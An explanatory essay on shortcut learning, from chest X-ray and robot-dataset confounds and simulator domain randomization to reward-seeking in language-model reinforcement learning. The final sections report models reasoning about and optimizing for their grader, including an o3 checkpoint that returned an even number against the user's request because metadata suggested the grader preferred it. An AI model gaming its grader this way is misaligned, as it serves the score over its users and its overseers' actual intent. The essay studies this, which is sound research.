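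Some shortcuts are the same in every hospital. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest drain, so X-rays of collapsed lungs often show one. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-world Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) describes the drain as a typical shortcut. A model that looks for drains may pass a test at a new hospital, because doctors there use drains too. Zech and colleagues point out that it could miss patients in an emergency department who have not yet received one. Adding hospitals does not remove this correlation; the data would have to include enough untreated patients.

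### Why merged robot datasets tie the viewpoint to the task

Robot laboratories collect data slowly, so developers combine the recordings of many laboratories to train general-purpose policies. The largest open collection, Open X-Embodiment, holds more than a million episodes. Each laboratory used its own cameras to record its own robot doing its own tasks. The camera's viewpoint therefore reveals the laboratory, which narrows down the task.

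In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) studied 27 datasets from this collection. Most contain fewer than ten distinct tasks, and only 3.7% of dataset pairs share any task. Images vary much less within each dataset than in ordinary image collections, and they hardly overlap between datasets. In a simulator, Xing and colleagues told three policies trained on the collection to put a spoon on a towel, a task from one of the merged datasets. All three consistently went to pick up a Coke instead, a task that occurs only in another dataset.

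Their mathematical model measures how much the viewpoint reveals about the task. Let u be the factors that should determine the robot's action, such as the instruction, and v the factors that should not, such as the viewpoint. The *entropy* H(u) is the average number of bits needed to identify u. The *mutual information* I(u, v) is the average number of those bits that knowing v saves. Suppose two datasets of equal size share no tasks or viewpoints, and that u and v are independent within each.

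Identifying a task then takes one bit to say which dataset it belongs to, plus the average entropy of tasks within a dataset. The same holds for viewpoints:

H(u) = 1 + (H(u₁) + H(u₂))/2

H(v) = 1 + (H(v₁) + H(v₂))/2

Knowing the viewpoint reveals the dataset and nothing else about the task, so I(u, v) is exactly one bit. Write C for the sum of the four entropies within the datasets, H(u₁) + H(u₂) + H(v₁) + H(v₂). The normalized mutual information is

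2·I(u, v) / (H(u) + H(v)) = 2 / (2 + C/2) = 4 / (C + 4)

If each dataset has equally common tasks and equally common viewpoints, the results are as follows.

| Tasks and viewpoints per dataset | C | Normalized information | Unnormalized information | Tasks left once the viewpoint is known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of each | 0 | 1 | 1 bit | 1 of 2 |
| 2 of each | 4 | 0.5 | 1 bit | 2 of 4 |
| 8 of each | 12 | 0.25 | 1 bit | 8 of 16 |

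Xing and colleagues conclude that more variety within each dataset weakens the correlation, which is true of the normalized measure. The unnormalized information stays at one bit however large C becomes, because the viewpoint always rules out half of the tasks. Variety helps by making the shortcut less useful on its own. With one task per dataset, a robot can ignore its instructions and still do everything right in training. With eight, it has to read the instruction to choose among them, but it has still never seen the other laboratory's eight tasks from this viewpoint.

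Merging more datasets makes the problem worse if they have nothing in common. With m such datasets of equal size, the viewpoint carries log₂ m bits of information about the task, or about 4.8 bits for 27 datasets.

The same work also gives an upper bound on the normalized information for datasets that overlap. The bound falls to zero when both datasets contain the same tasks and the same viewpoints, which cannot be right in general because the proportions matter too. Suppose two laboratories share two tasks and two viewpoints, but the first uses task 1 and viewpoint 1 each 99% of the time, and the second uses task 2 and viewpoint 2 each 99% of the time. Every combination occurs, yet the viewpoint still predicts the task 98% of the time and carries 0.86 bits of information about it. Similarly, Zech and colleagues' hospitals both had patients with and without pneumonia, but in very different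 proportions.

### Experiments with viewpoints and tasks

Xing and colleagues tested these ideas with a simulated arm that has to put a bowl on a plate. The bowl starts in one of ten places, and the instruction names the place. They built two datasets, each with its own starting places and its own range of camera angles, and trained policies on both together. Then they swapped the viewpoints, so the robot saw one dataset's starting places from the other's angles.

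Xing and colleagues tested three policies: Diffusion Policy, which receives no instructions, and MiniVLA and π0, which do. Only π0 had been pretrained on large robot datasets. All three could fail completely on the swapped combinations. Widening the range of angles within each dataset, or moving the two ranges closer together, reduced reliance on the shortcut and brought success above zero. Adding starting places helped the two policies that read instructions but not Diffusion Policy. They chose camera settings around the point where each policy's behavior changed, so the experiments show which changes help, but not how often real datasets are bad enough to cause the failure.

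Added variety did harm when Xing and colleagues raised the number of viewpoints from two to ten by giving each of the ten tasks its own. MiniVLA's success on the swapped combinations fell to zero, although a count of viewpoints would have shown a fivefold improvement. With two viewpoints and five tasks for each, the viewpoint provides one bit of information about the task, or a normalized value of 0.46. With ten viewpoints, it identifies the task completely, which corresponds to 3.3 bits, or a normalized value of 1.

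This can happen by accident within a single laboratory. In one of the merged datasets, from Berkeley, people moving around the room changed the background over time while the researchers switched from one task to the next, so background and task changed together.

Xing and colleagues also fine-tuned π0 on a real robot arm. Two bags lay on the table in every recording. The left camera filmed all 20 demonstrations with one bag, and the right camera filmed all 20 with the other. They then gave the model each instruction with the other camera's view and compared three versions of the training data.

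| Training data | Success on swapped combinations | Shortcut score (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Two bags, one viewpoint each | 20% | 0.6 |
| The same, plus a third object filmed from both viewpoints | 75% | 0 |
| The same, plus synthetic images from the other viewpoint | 55% | 0.15 |

Human reviewers watched videos of the trials and assigned the shortcut score. A score of 1 means the robot always ignored the instruction and did what it had learned to do from that viewpoint.

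Xing and colleagues call the recordings of the third object a *bridge* between the two datasets. The bridge never shows either bag from its missing viewpoint. If each viewpoint's data is split evenly between its bag and the third object, the bridge reduces the information that the viewpoint gives about the object from one bit to half a bit. A policy could still fit all the data by using the instruction only when it mentions the third object and relying on the viewpoint otherwise. π0 did not do this. The data alone could not guarantee that result, so it also reflects how the network generalizes.

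The real-arm experiment is small, with ten trials per condition. If each success rate combines the two swapped conditions, the three rates are 4, 15 and 11 out of 20. The difference between 4 and 15 is unlikely to be chance, but the difference between the bridge and the synthetic images, 15 versus 11, could easily be. The bridge also added demonstrations, so some of its benefit may have come from the extra data.

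Xing and colleagues did not identify which correlations cause policies trained on all of Open X-Embodiment to fail, and they did not test their remedies at that scale. They mostly measured visual variety, because they had no good way to measure other kinds, such as variety in how the robot grasps things. They looked for remedies only in the data, not in the network or the training method.

### Crossed designs and bridging data

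Statisticians have long planned combinations of values in advance to keep factors from varying together. A *crossed design* combines each value of one factor with several values of another. Suppose instead that four designers each build one kitchen, and no two use the same cabinet color, handle or camera height. The kitchens include four values of each factor but only four of the 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 possible combinations, so any one factor predicts the other two perfectly.

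A *full factorial* design includes all 64 combinations. If each combination is equally common, no factor or group of factors predicts any other factor. The number of kitchens required grows quickly with the number of factors, and ten factors with four values each would need 1,048,576.

A *fractional factorial* design keeps a balanced part of the full set. For example, if the values of each factor are numbered from 0 to 3, the design can include all 16 combinations of color and handle, and set the camera height to the remainder when color plus handle is divided by four. Every pair of values from any two factors then occurs exactly once, so no single factor predicts another. But color and handle together still determine the camera height, so a network that combined the two could use them as a shortcut.

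*Bridging data* connects existing sources. The first designer's kitchen can be turned into the second's in three steps, by changing the camera height, then the handle, then the color. The third step produces the second designer's kitchen, which already exists, so connecting the two takes only two new kitchens. Connecting the first designer's kitchen to all three others takes six new kitchens, which makes ten with the original four. If each factor simply adds its own effect to the robot's score, ten combinations are the fewest from which an analyst could separate all the effects.

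| Design | Combinations | What remains tied together |
|---|---|---|
| One kitchen per designer | 4 | every factor to every other |
| Bridging data | 10 | many pairs of values never occur together |
| Fractional factorial | 16 | the third factor to the other two combined |
| Full factorial | 64 | nothing among these three factors |

The third object in Xing and colleagues' experiment on a real arm was the simplest kind of bridge. A full factorial of two bags and two cameras would have needed only four combinations, the same number as in the bridged data, and would have included the test conditions. A bridge is more useful when nobody can film the old tasks again, which is usually the case with data from other laboratories.

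### Robot studies that compared designs

Gao, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Data Collection for Robotic Manipulation via Compositional Generalization*, compared several ways to vary a scene while collecting demonstrations. Their measure of effort was the number of times someone had to change a factor. Besides full factorial and random designs, they tested three cheaper ones:

- *L* changes one factor at a time and returns the others to their starting values.
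- *Stair* also changes one factor at a time but keeps the earlier changes.
- *Diagonal* changes every factor at once and never reuses a value.

For three factors with four values each, L and Stair need ten combinations and Diagonal needs four. In simulation, with equal numbers of demonstrations, these designs generally did better than random combinations.

Diagonal's success is surprising because it pairs the factors one to one, as in the ten-viewpoint experiment in which MiniVLA failed. Diagonal probably succeeds because four of the five factors in Gao and colleagues' simulations, such as table texture, affect how the scene looks but not what the robot should do. A policy gains little by predicting one such factor from another. Mutual information shows that a shortcut is available, but the shortcut does harm only if it can replace something the robot needs to attend to.

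On a real robot, a policy trained with one of the less laborious designs succeeded in 59 of 90 tests with new combinations of factors. A policy trained on the same amount of data without deliberate variation succeeded in 22 of 90. In new environments, the success rates were 77.5% with deliberate variation and 2.5% without it. These results compare variation with no variation, so they do not show which crossed design is best.

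Earlier training mattered almost as much. When the policy trained on varied data did not also learn from a large existing robot dataset, it succeeded in only 28 of the 90 tests and in 27.5% of trials in new environments. Crossing the factors was therefore not enough alone to make the robot combine them, and neither is earlier training, since the π0 model that confused the two bags had also seen large robot datasets.

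Qi and colleagues used their ranking of instruction words to decide which combinations to collect. Their design, called V, takes two neighboring diagonals of the grid of combinations and adds the combinations that pair one value of a weaker factor with every value of a stronger one. For verbs and colors, the robot might practice grasping objects of every color, so that color no longer predicts the verb.

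Given the same number of demonstrations and changes, V matched or beat both L and random sampling in most simulated comparisons. It beat the better of the two by 10 percentage points for color and object type, and by 7 for color and position. When all five parts of the instruction varied, V did better with 400 demonstrations than the other two did with 800. V did clearly worse in one case, verb and size with the policy π0.5, where it reached 51% and random sampling reached 68%. Qi and colleagues suggest that size is hard to learn from comparing objects, so extra examples of it are less useful.

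These designs cross only the factors that someone thought to list. Zech and colleagues trained a network that identified with 100% accuracy whether a portable X-ray at Mount Sinai came from an inpatient ward or the emergency department. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%). They discovered only after looking through the images by hand that the two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and that the emergency department's images were stored with black and white reversed.

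## What stays fixed when one simulator's parameters are randomized

A simulator computes each step of an episode as

next state = F(state, action, ξ)

Domain randomization varies the *parameters* ξ, such as masses, friction coefficients and delays, but every episode runs the same *structure* F, the code that uses those parameters. This code includes the contact solver, which computes the forces between touching bodies; the time integrator, which advances the motion in small steps; and the motor model, which turns a command into a torque. The survey *World Models* (2026) gives rigid-body contact as an example of an assumption that randomization leaves in place even if it is wrong.

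Suppose the team's engine computes a drawer's resistance as c·v, a constant times the drawer's speed. A drawer at rest then offers no resistance, so even a light pull opens it slowly. A real drawer may stay shut until the pull exceeds some threshold. No value of c creates a threshold, so randomizing c over any range never gives the robot a drawer that stays shut under a light pull. According to Muratore and colleagues, simulators often underestimate friction, and the resulting motor commands can be too weak to get a real robot moving.

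Motors cause a similar problem. In *Isaac Sim-to-Real* (2026), a four-legged robot trained in 4,096 simulated environments at once, with randomized foot friction, body mass and starting positions. Transfer to the real robot was a significant problem until the developers added a neural network that models the motors' nonlinear behavior. *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026) isolates a similar mismatch in simulation. The test robot's joints flexed like springs, which the randomized parameters could not represent. A policy trained with ordinary randomization ended up at 0.00 m/s. One trained while a neural network perturbed its joint torques walked at 0.36 m/s, less than half the commanded speed.

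Whether something counts as a parameter or as structure can change. If the team adds a threshold force to its drawer model, sticking becomes a parameter. A parameter that nobody varies has the same effect as fixed structure. *SKooP* (2026) trained a legged robot with randomized friction, mass and pushes in the simulator Isaac Gym, which sets the inertia of the motors' rotors to zero by default. That setting causes failure in MuJoCo.

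Switching engines also does not always change much. In *∇Mimic* (2026), humanoid policies transferred between two engines with no measurable loss when both used the same robot model and the same number of solver iterations. But letting the robot's limbs collide with each other lowered one policy's score from 0.87 to 0.75. If two engines both ignored such collisions, their scores could match exactly and still be too high.

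### Training in several simulators at once

In *PolySim*, Lei, Zhou and colleagues (2025) varied the simulator's structure by training a humanoid robot, the Unitree G1, to imitate 14 motions in up to three simulators in parallel (Isaac Gym, Isaac Sim and Genesis). They tested it in a fourth, MuJoCo. Their software matched friction, masses, motor settings and time steps across the simulators as closely as possible, so that the remaining differences would come from components such as the contact solver. The main tests used no parameter randomization. A trial failed if the average position error across the robot's body parts ever exceeded half a meter.

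Policies trained in a single simulator had the following success rates.

| Trained in | Isaac Gym | Isaac Sim | Genesis | MuJoCo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isaac Gym | 100% | 32.1% | 22.9% | 50.0% |
| Isaac Sim | 14.3% | 95.7% | 60.0% | 3.6% |
| Genesis | 4.3% | 72.1% | 100% | 12.1% |

Training in all three simulators raised success in MuJoCo to 56.4%, which is 52.8 percentage points higher than training in Isaac Sim alone but only 6.4 points higher than training in Isaac Gym alone. The published rates are consistent with ten trials of each motion, which would make the smaller gain 79 successes against 70 out of 140, a difference chance could easily produce. The stronger argument for using several simulators is that a team cannot tell beforehand which one to trust. Training in Isaac Gym gave better results than training in Isaac Sim when tested in MuJoCo, but worse results when tested in Genesis.

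Adding a second simulator did not always help. Policies trained in Isaac Sim and Genesis together had a 10.0% success rate in MuJoCo, slightly lower than with Genesis alone. But in Isaac Gym the same pair reached 40.0%, far above either alone. The simulators also had to run in parallel. When Lei and colleagues trained policies in one simulator after another, success in unseen simulators rose by at most 4.9% and in two cases fell, which they attribute to the policy forgetting earlier training. Running all three in parallel took 5.0 seconds per training iteration, compared with 4.7 for Genesis alone.

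The comparison with parameter randomization uses a single motion, called Kobe. Policies trained with randomized parameters in either Isaac simulator succeeded in 10% of trials in MuJoCo. Training in both without randomization also gave 10% success, but reduced the average position error from at least 273 mm to 178 mm. Adding Genesis as a third simulator raised success to 100%.

Lei and colleagues do not say whether the two Isaac simulators share a physics engine. Both are NVIDIA products, commonly associated with the company's PhysX engine. If they do share it, they count as one source of contact-solver variation, which would help explain why only Genesis helped with Kobe. But a shared engine would apparently not make the two simulators equivalent, since policies moved between them succeeded only 14.3% and 32.1% of the time, compared with 60.0% and 72.1% between Isaac Sim and Genesis. Different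 versions, different default settings or imperfect matching could all make the Isaac simulators behave differently. Running each simulator's policies in the others is therefore a better test of how much they differ than comparing engine names.

Lei and colleagues also tested policies on a real G1. The policies had been trained in several simulators with randomized parameters, and all of them worked without further training. Lei and colleagues gave no comparative success rates for policies trained in a single simulator, so the trial shows that the combination can work on a real robot but not that the extra simulators were responsible.

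### When a mixture of simulators is closer to reality

Lei and colleagues support their method with a theorem. Let T₀(s, a) be the real distribution of the next state after action a in state s, and T_i(s, a) the distribution in simulator i. The error of simulator i is its largest Wasserstein distance from reality:

Δ_i = max over s and a of W( T₀(s, a), T_i(s, a) )

A policy's return in the simulator then differs from its real return by at most a constant times Δ_i. The theorem concludes that the best mixture Σw_i T_i in the convex hull of the simulators has a smaller gap than any single simulator. The proof assumes that some mixture is closer to reality than every simulator.

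That assumption can fail in the team's kitchen. If all the simulators predict that a light pull opens a drawer by 1 cm, but the real drawer sticks, every weighted mixture of them also predicts 1 cm. When all the simulators share the best one's largest error, no choice of weights can reduce it.

Errors in opposite directions do not cancel either. Suppose a drawer moves 2 cm in reality, but one engine predicts 1 cm and another predicts 3 cm. An equal mixture predicts each value half the time, so its Wasserstein distance from reality is still 1 cm. Whenever the real outcome is certain, the mixture's error in each situation is the weighted average of the simulators' errors. Mixing can therefore lower the largest error across situations only if the simulators have their largest errors in different situations. If one engine is 2 cm off for drawers and exact for mugs, and the other is the reverse,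 an equal mixture is 1 cm off for both.

The proof also uses the weights that bring the mixture closest to reality, which a developer cannot find without knowing T₀. With other weights, the mixture can be worse than the best simulator. The proof further assumes that the bounds are tight. If they are not, a lower upper bound on the gap does not imply a smaller gap.

Training in several simulators may still help. A robot that can open both the 1 cm drawer and the 3 cm drawer may well open the 2 cm one, even though the mixture of engines is no closer to reality than either engine. The benefit would come from how the policy generalizes, which the theorem does not cover.

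### Parameters that depend on one another

Even within a single engine, the distribution of the parameters can be wrong in ways you can't see by checking each parameter's range separately. Muratore and colleagues report that the vast majority of methods give each parameter its own distribution, usually normal or uniform, and draw from it independently. This is simple but produces combinations of values that cannot exist.

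Wooden cubes with sides of 5 to 10 cm and densities of 0.4 to 0.8 grams per cubic centimeter have masses of 50 to 800 grams. If the simulator draws side and mass independently and uniformly from these ranges, only a quarter of the simulated cubes have a density within the range for wood, and some are up to eight times as dense as the densest wood. If a scene had five unrelated pairs of parameters like this one, fewer than one scene in a thousand would have possible values for all five. The robot also cannot learn from these scenes that larger cubes are heavier, which would help it decide how firmly to grip before it lifts.

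Independent draws can also make a common situation very rare in training. On a cold morning, all six joints of a robot arm may be stiff at once. If the simulator draws each joint's friction independently, all six values fall in the stiffest tenth of their ranges in only one episode in a million.

Randomizing parameters independently is still useful because it prevents shortcuts such as choosing a grip by cabinet color. The team has to judge which dependences will hold wherever the robot works, since that can't be determined from the simulator alone. The team should keep those that will, like the one between a block's size and its mass, and break those that may not, like the one between a cabinet's color and its handles.

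### Ways to choose the distribution

*Structured domain randomization* builds known dependences into the order of the draws. The generator might choose a type of kitchen, then a floor plan suited to it, then objects that belong on each surface:

p(ξ) = p(kitchen) · p(floor plan | kitchen) · p(objects | floor plan)

Sampling each wooden block's side length and density, then calculating its mass from them, makes every block physically possible. Muratore and colleagues give an example in which rules that link parameters are unavoidable. Changing the sizes of stacked cubes without moving them makes the cubes overlap or lose contact, so the simulator has to place each cube relative to its neighbors.

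A team can also fit the distribution to recordings from a real robot. *DROPO* (2022) sets the simulator to a recorded state, replays the recorded actions under many draws of the parameters, and calculates how likely the real outcome was. It then adjusts the distribution to make the recordings as likely as possible. Muratore and colleagues note that other methods estimate a full joint distribution, including correlations between parameters.

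Suppose the recordings show that a block takes 2 newtons to slide. It could weigh 5 newtons with a friction coefficient of 0.4, or 10 newtons with a coefficient of 0.2. A joint distribution can be limited to such pairs, whereas independent ranges with the same limits would include blocks that take anything from 1 to 4 newtons. This correlation describes uncertainty about one block, not a tendency for heavy blocks to be slippery. To learn how weight and friction vary together in people's homes, the team would need recordings from many homes.

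*Automatic domain randomization* instead sets the ranges according to the robot's progress. OpenAI used it to train a robot hand to solve a Rubik's cube. Muratore and colleagues describe the method as widening each parameter's range individually until performance drops by more than a set amount. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) adds that it starts from calibrated values and can also narrow a range, but adjusts only the parameters that the developers selected. Because each range has its own limits, the ranges together always form a box, which includes the impossible blocks as well as the possible ones.

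*Active Domain Randomization* (Mehta, Diaz and colleagues, 2019) keeps the parameter ranges fixed but changes how often training samples each part of them. It rewards a second network for proposing settings in which the robot behaves differently than in a reference environment. In a simulated moon landing where the main engine's strength varied from 8 to 20, uniform sampling produced agents that failed with weak engines. Active sampling did nearly as well as a range hand-picked to concentrate on weak engines.

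The method does not distinguish difficult settings from impossible ones. Mehta and colleagues first let the engine strength go as low as 6, and the sampler concentrated on values that made landing almost impossible. The resulting agents performed poorly until the researchers raised the lower limit. Minimax regret would avoid this particular problem, because regret is zero when landing is impossible.

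Active sampling can help somewhat outside the training ranges. In a simulated puck-pushing task, it beat uniform sampling in all but one of the test regions outside those ranges. These regions had lower values of the same two parameters, friction and damping, so the test does not show that the method helps with a factor that was not randomized. On two real robot arms, with 125 trials per method and setting, policies trained with active sampling did as well as or better than those trained with uniform sampling and were more consistent.

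| Method | What determines the distribution | Dependence between parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Independent ranges | the team's guesses | none |
| Structured | the team's rules | wherever the team wrote a rule |
| Fitted to recordings | real data | yes, if the fitted form allows it |
| Automatic | performance at the edge of each range | none |
| Active | where the robot's behavior changes most | yes, but it reflects the robot's behavior, not the world |

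All five methods choose values of ξ and leave F as it was.

### What the theory of transfer assumes

To prove that randomization can transfer, Chen and Hu assume that one of the N simulators has exactly the dynamics of the real environment. Let the *sim-to-real gap* be the difference in real return between the best possible policy and the one that randomization produces. Suppose that a single policy, called the base policy, loses at most C in each simulator compared with the best policy for that simulator. The policy that randomization finds has an average return at least as high as the base policy's, so its average loss is also at most C. Its losses cannot be negative, so its loss in any one simulator is at most its total loss, which is at most N·C. One of the simulators has the real dynamics, so the gap is at most N·C.

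The remaining step is to find a good base policy. If the simulators are clearly different, the robot can start with actions whose outcomes distinguish them, rule out the simulators that do not match what it observes, and then act optimally for the one that remains. The policy needs memory to do this. The gap then grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps H. If some simulators are nearly alike, the robot may never identify the right one, but the gap still grows no faster than about √H, so the loss per step shrinks as the task gets longer. Chen and Hu prove that no policy can improve on √H in the worst case.

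They also assume that the robot can get from any state to any other in a limited expected number of steps. This assumption fails if the robot breaks a mug to find out how fragile the mug is. Without the assumption, the gap can grow in proportion to H, which is the worst possible rate.

The process of elimination can mislead a robot if the real environment is not in the set. Suppose a robot with memory pulls lightly on a drawer that sticks. In its simulator, the closest match is a drawer with a very high c, which opens extremely slowly. The best response to such a drawer might be to keep pulling and wait, in which case the robot would keep pulling on a drawer that never moves.

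*Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization* gives the corresponding theory for fitting a normal distribution over the parameters to recordings by maximum likelihood. If some setting of the simulator's parameters reproduces the real dynamics and the recordings are informative enough, the fitted distribution shrinks to a single point at the true parameters as the data grow. If the recordings are consistent with several parameter settings, as with the block that takes 2 newtons to slide, the estimate approaches the set of distributions that explain the data equally well. Shrinking to a point suits a robot that will always work in the recorded setting, but a household robot also needs to be ready for other homes.

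An appendix drops the assumption that reality belongs to the family. Let Δ now be the largest difference, over all states and actions, between the probabilities that the fitted simulator and reality give to any event. If the reward at each step is between 0 and 1, then

real gap ≤ gap in the fitted simulator + 2H²Δ

The theorem's penalty is 4H²Δ, but its proof gives a tighter 2H²Δ. The return over H steps is at most H, so for a 100-step task the bound is informative only if Δ is below 0.5%. If a drawer sticks in reality but moves with probability 1 in the simulator, Δ is 1 and the penalty is 20,000, while the maximum return is 100. A robot might do far better than this worst-case bound, which covers states that it may never visit. But more recordings cannot reduce Δ to zero if no setting of the parameters makes the drawer stick.

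### Measuring parameters or modeling what is missing

*How Should a Simulation-to-Reality Transfer Budget Be Spent?* (2026) supports measuring parameters before randomizing when data can determine them. In one of its examples, the initial estimate of a mass was 1.0 and the training range extended 50% either way, which excluded the true value of 2.0. However, the "real" system in these experiments was a simulation that obeyed the same equations as the training simulator. The paper therefore limits its conclusion to that case, and predicts that broad randomization will be more useful when the simulator's structure is wrong.

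*Race to Recovery* (2026) fitted a model of a racing vehicle to 1.5-second windows of real driving logs. It then randomized the most uncertain steering and acceleration parameters, along with the four tire parameters that mattered most. Fitting narrowed the gap between the model and the real vehicle but didn't close it, partly because the model's accuracy was limited and partly because the vehicle's behavior changed with battery level and tire wear. A low battery or worn tires could shift several parameters at once, and drawing each parameter independently would rarely reproduce that combination.

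Broad randomization can widen the gap between simulation and reality when the simulator's structure is wrong. *Bridging the Sim-to-Real Gap in Parallel-Link Leg Mechanisms via Simulator-Side Dynamics Normalization* (2026) studied a robot whose motors move its legs through linkages. Randomizing the link parameters widely increased the difference between simulated and real velocity when the robot walked in a circle. It reduced the difference in ground forces when the robot pitched in place, but modeling how the linkages distribute inertia and damping worked better in both tests. The paper recommends modeling the linkages first and using randomization for the uncertainty that remains.

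Such modeling is harder when nobody can write down the missing equations. *TAM* (2026) notes that a motor's delays, limits and hidden internal states may not reduce to a few parameters, and that several parameter settings can produce the same motion. An alternative is to learn a motor model from real data, as was done for the four-legged robot. This changes F itself, but every simulated environment then depends on the same recordings. If the recordings come only from a cool, fully charged robot, every environment will simulate motors in that condition.

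## Language-model training tasks that share a grader, a format or an author

Developers train language models on tasks from many subjects and with many tools, and one training run can mix algebra problems, broken software to repair and questions from patients. In *reinforcement learning* (RL) on these tasks, the model makes several attempts at each task, a *grader* scores them, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. The grader can be a program that runs tests on the model's code, or another language model that checks the answer against a list of criteria. Developers call the method RL with verifiable rewards when a program can check the answers.

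A widely used algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares the attempts at a task with one another. An attempt with reward r gets the score

advantage = (r − average reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Each update raises the probability of attempts with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of the others. In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) trained a model with 100 such updates, each using 16 attempts at each of 32 tasks. In total, the model made 51,200 graded attempts at no more than 3,200 different tasks.

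The tasks also have features in common even when their subjects differ. Every task has a grader. Many use the same format, such as a conversation with one user, and a single language model may have written thousands of the tasks. If these features stay fixed while subjects and tools vary, they are shared factors, like the physics engine behind the simulated kitchens.

### Why adding tasks does not separate the task from its grader

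Suppose a developer wants a model to fix bugs, and the grader runs tests on the repaired program. If the tests pass exactly when the bug is gone, a model that tries to fix bugs behaves the same as one that tries to satisfy the grader. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call the second tendency *reward-seeking* in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. A model is reward-seeking to the degree that it forms beliefs about its grader and acts on what it thinks will score well. A model can earn high rewards without doing this, for instance by learning a good solution to each kind of task.

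The kitchen team could separate cabinet color from handle shape by adding white cabinets with knobs, and moving a few coins helped the agents in CoinRun. Here, no added task can reward fixing the bug over passing the tests. If the developer adds tasks whose tests contain a mistake, the two strategies require different code, but the reward goes to the code that passes the tests. If the developer then corrects the tests, both strategies earn the same reward again. Højmark and colleagues therefore expect that a wider range of training tasks will not be enough to remove reward-seeking.

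Using many different graders solves part of the problem, because a habit that suits one grader, such as writing long answers, will fail with a grader that penalizes length. But working out what each grader rewards and then doing it succeeds with all of them.

Højmark and colleagues found examples in versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during training, before any safety training. In one test, the user asked for a random odd number, but stray metadata indicated that a grader rewarded even ones. The model reasoned that it should satisfy the grader and returned 4. The researchers picked this transcript for its clarity. Across their tests for reward-seeking, two of the saved versions reasoned openly about the grader in 30 to 32% of transcripts and took actions aimed at it in 39 to 42%.

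Such a model can also be wrong about what the grader rewards. OpenAI describes a model that correctly recognizes that it is being tested on whether it will refuse dangerous instructions, but wrongly concludes that following instructions earns the reward.

Training could also favor motives other than reward-seeking. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* places reward-seeking in a larger family of motives that earn as much reward as possible, and says it is far from certain that any of them will arise.

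### A toy model of general and local strategies

A model may learn good solutions to its tasks before it learns to reason about its grader. The blog post *Physics of RL* (2026) uses a mathematical toy model to study which strategy prevails. It divides attempts at a task into those that reason about the grader and those that rely on a local skill, such as a method for one type of equation.

Let p be the probability that an attempt reasons about the grader, s the average reward of such attempts, and ℓ the average reward of the others. The average reward in the task is then

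R = p·s + (1−p)·ℓ

The simplest version treats the log-odds of p, s and ℓ as the quantities that training adjusts, and moves each in proportion to its effect on R. They change at these rates:

log-odds of p: a · p(1−p) · (s − ℓ)

log-odds of s: b · p · s(1−s)

log-odds of ℓ: c · (1−p) · ℓ(1−ℓ)

The constants a, b and c, called the *learnabilities*, determine how quickly training changes each quantity. Reasoning about the grader becomes more common as long as it earns more reward than the local skill, but it spreads slowly while it is rare. Each skill improves only through the attempts that use it.

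Suppose that p, the share of attempts that reason about the grader, starts at 1%. Suppose also that these attempts earn 0.5 on average, the others earn 0.2, and all three learnabilities are equal. Nearly all the practice then goes to the local skill. By the time the local skill also earns 0.5, p has risen only to about 1.01%, and reasoning about the grader no longer has an advantage.

Now add more tasks, all alike, and let each pass on a fraction κ of any improvement to every other task. With n tasks, this multiplies the rate of change by

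1 + (n−1)κ

which is also the denominator in the formula for the effective number of environments. Suppose the habit of reasoning about the grader transfers with κ = 0.1, but neither skill transfers at all. While p is small, 1/p falls by about 1.125 times this multiplier before the local skill catches up. For p to rise from 1% to a large share of attempts, 1/p has to fall by nearly 100. The multiplier must therefore be about 89, which takes roughly 900 tasks.

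If only 0.1% of attempts reason about the grader at first, that strategy needs roughly 9,000 tasks to win. *Physics of RL* reports the same kind of relationship from its own calculations. The boundary between the two outcomes is close to a straight line on a plot with logarithmic axes, so a rarer strategy can still win if the training tasks are diverse enough.

This result depends on the habit of reasoning about the grader transferring between tasks more readily than the local skills do. If both transferred equally well, the multiplier would speed up both equally, and p in this example would stay near 1% however many tasks the developer added. If the skill of satisfying graders also transferred and the local skills did not, fewer than 900 tasks would be enough.

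*Physics of RL* also simulates tasks that differ, with more transfer between similar ones. Diversity again favors reward-seeking if reward-seeking has an advantage on average and transfers at least as well as the local skills. This condition is weaker than in the example with identical tasks, possibly because when tasks differ, reasoning about the grader can spread from tasks where it is already common to the rest.

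### Assumptions and objections

The toy model assumes that each attempt uses one strategy or the other, and that both can eventually earn a perfect score. It also assumes that practice with one does not improve the other, that transfer from different tasks is additive, and that training covers all the tasks in parallel. *Physics of RL* calls several of these assumptions unrealistic. It notes that if local skills also helped attempts that reason about the grader, as seems likely, reward-seeking would win out more easily.

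One reader of the post also pointed out that the model leaves out the effort of learning and using a strategy. If a model needs the local skill anyway to produce what the grader rewards, thinking about the grader as well adds effort without adding reward. Counting effort can also favor reward-seeking, because one general strategy might take less effort than thousands of local ones. Another reader thought that motives tied to a particular context might make the best strategies there easier to find, in which case local skills would have the higher learnability.

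A third objection is that useful skills are general too. Arithmetic, for example, transfers between many tasks, so diversity would also favor it. The toy model therefore predicts that diverse training favors whatever transfers well, and it is an assumption of the model that reasoning about the grader does.

When a commenter asked which distinction the post was meant to draw, its author answered that the aim was to separate models that merely act in ways that earn reward from models that reason about the grading process and optimize for it. The toy model was not meant to separate good behavior from bad, and a reward-seeker might behave well in unfamiliar situations if it reasoned about what a good grader would want. The commenter objected that this mixes up whether a model plans ahead with whether it treats the grading process as something it could change. A model might plan carefully to exploit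 a badly written objective without considering how to alter its own reward.

Nobody has yet measured the quantities that determine the outcome. *Physics of RL* proposes measuring them in small experiments, by giving a language model a known advantage from reasoning about the grader on some tasks and then training it on larger and larger sets of them. According to the post, existing large training runs are too complicated for testing the assumptions one at a time.

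### Which traits training selects

Evolutionary biologists use the *Price equation* to account for changes in the average level of a trait. In its standard form, with fitness scaled to average one, it is

change in average trait = Cov(trait, fitness) + average change in the trait from parent to offspring, weighted by fitness

The first term is selection and the second is transmission. In language-model training, attempts at a task correspond to organisms, and reward helps determine which attempts become more common. If the trait is 1 for attempts that reason about the grader and 0 for the others, its covariance with reward is p(1−p)(s−ℓ), the same expression as in the toy model.

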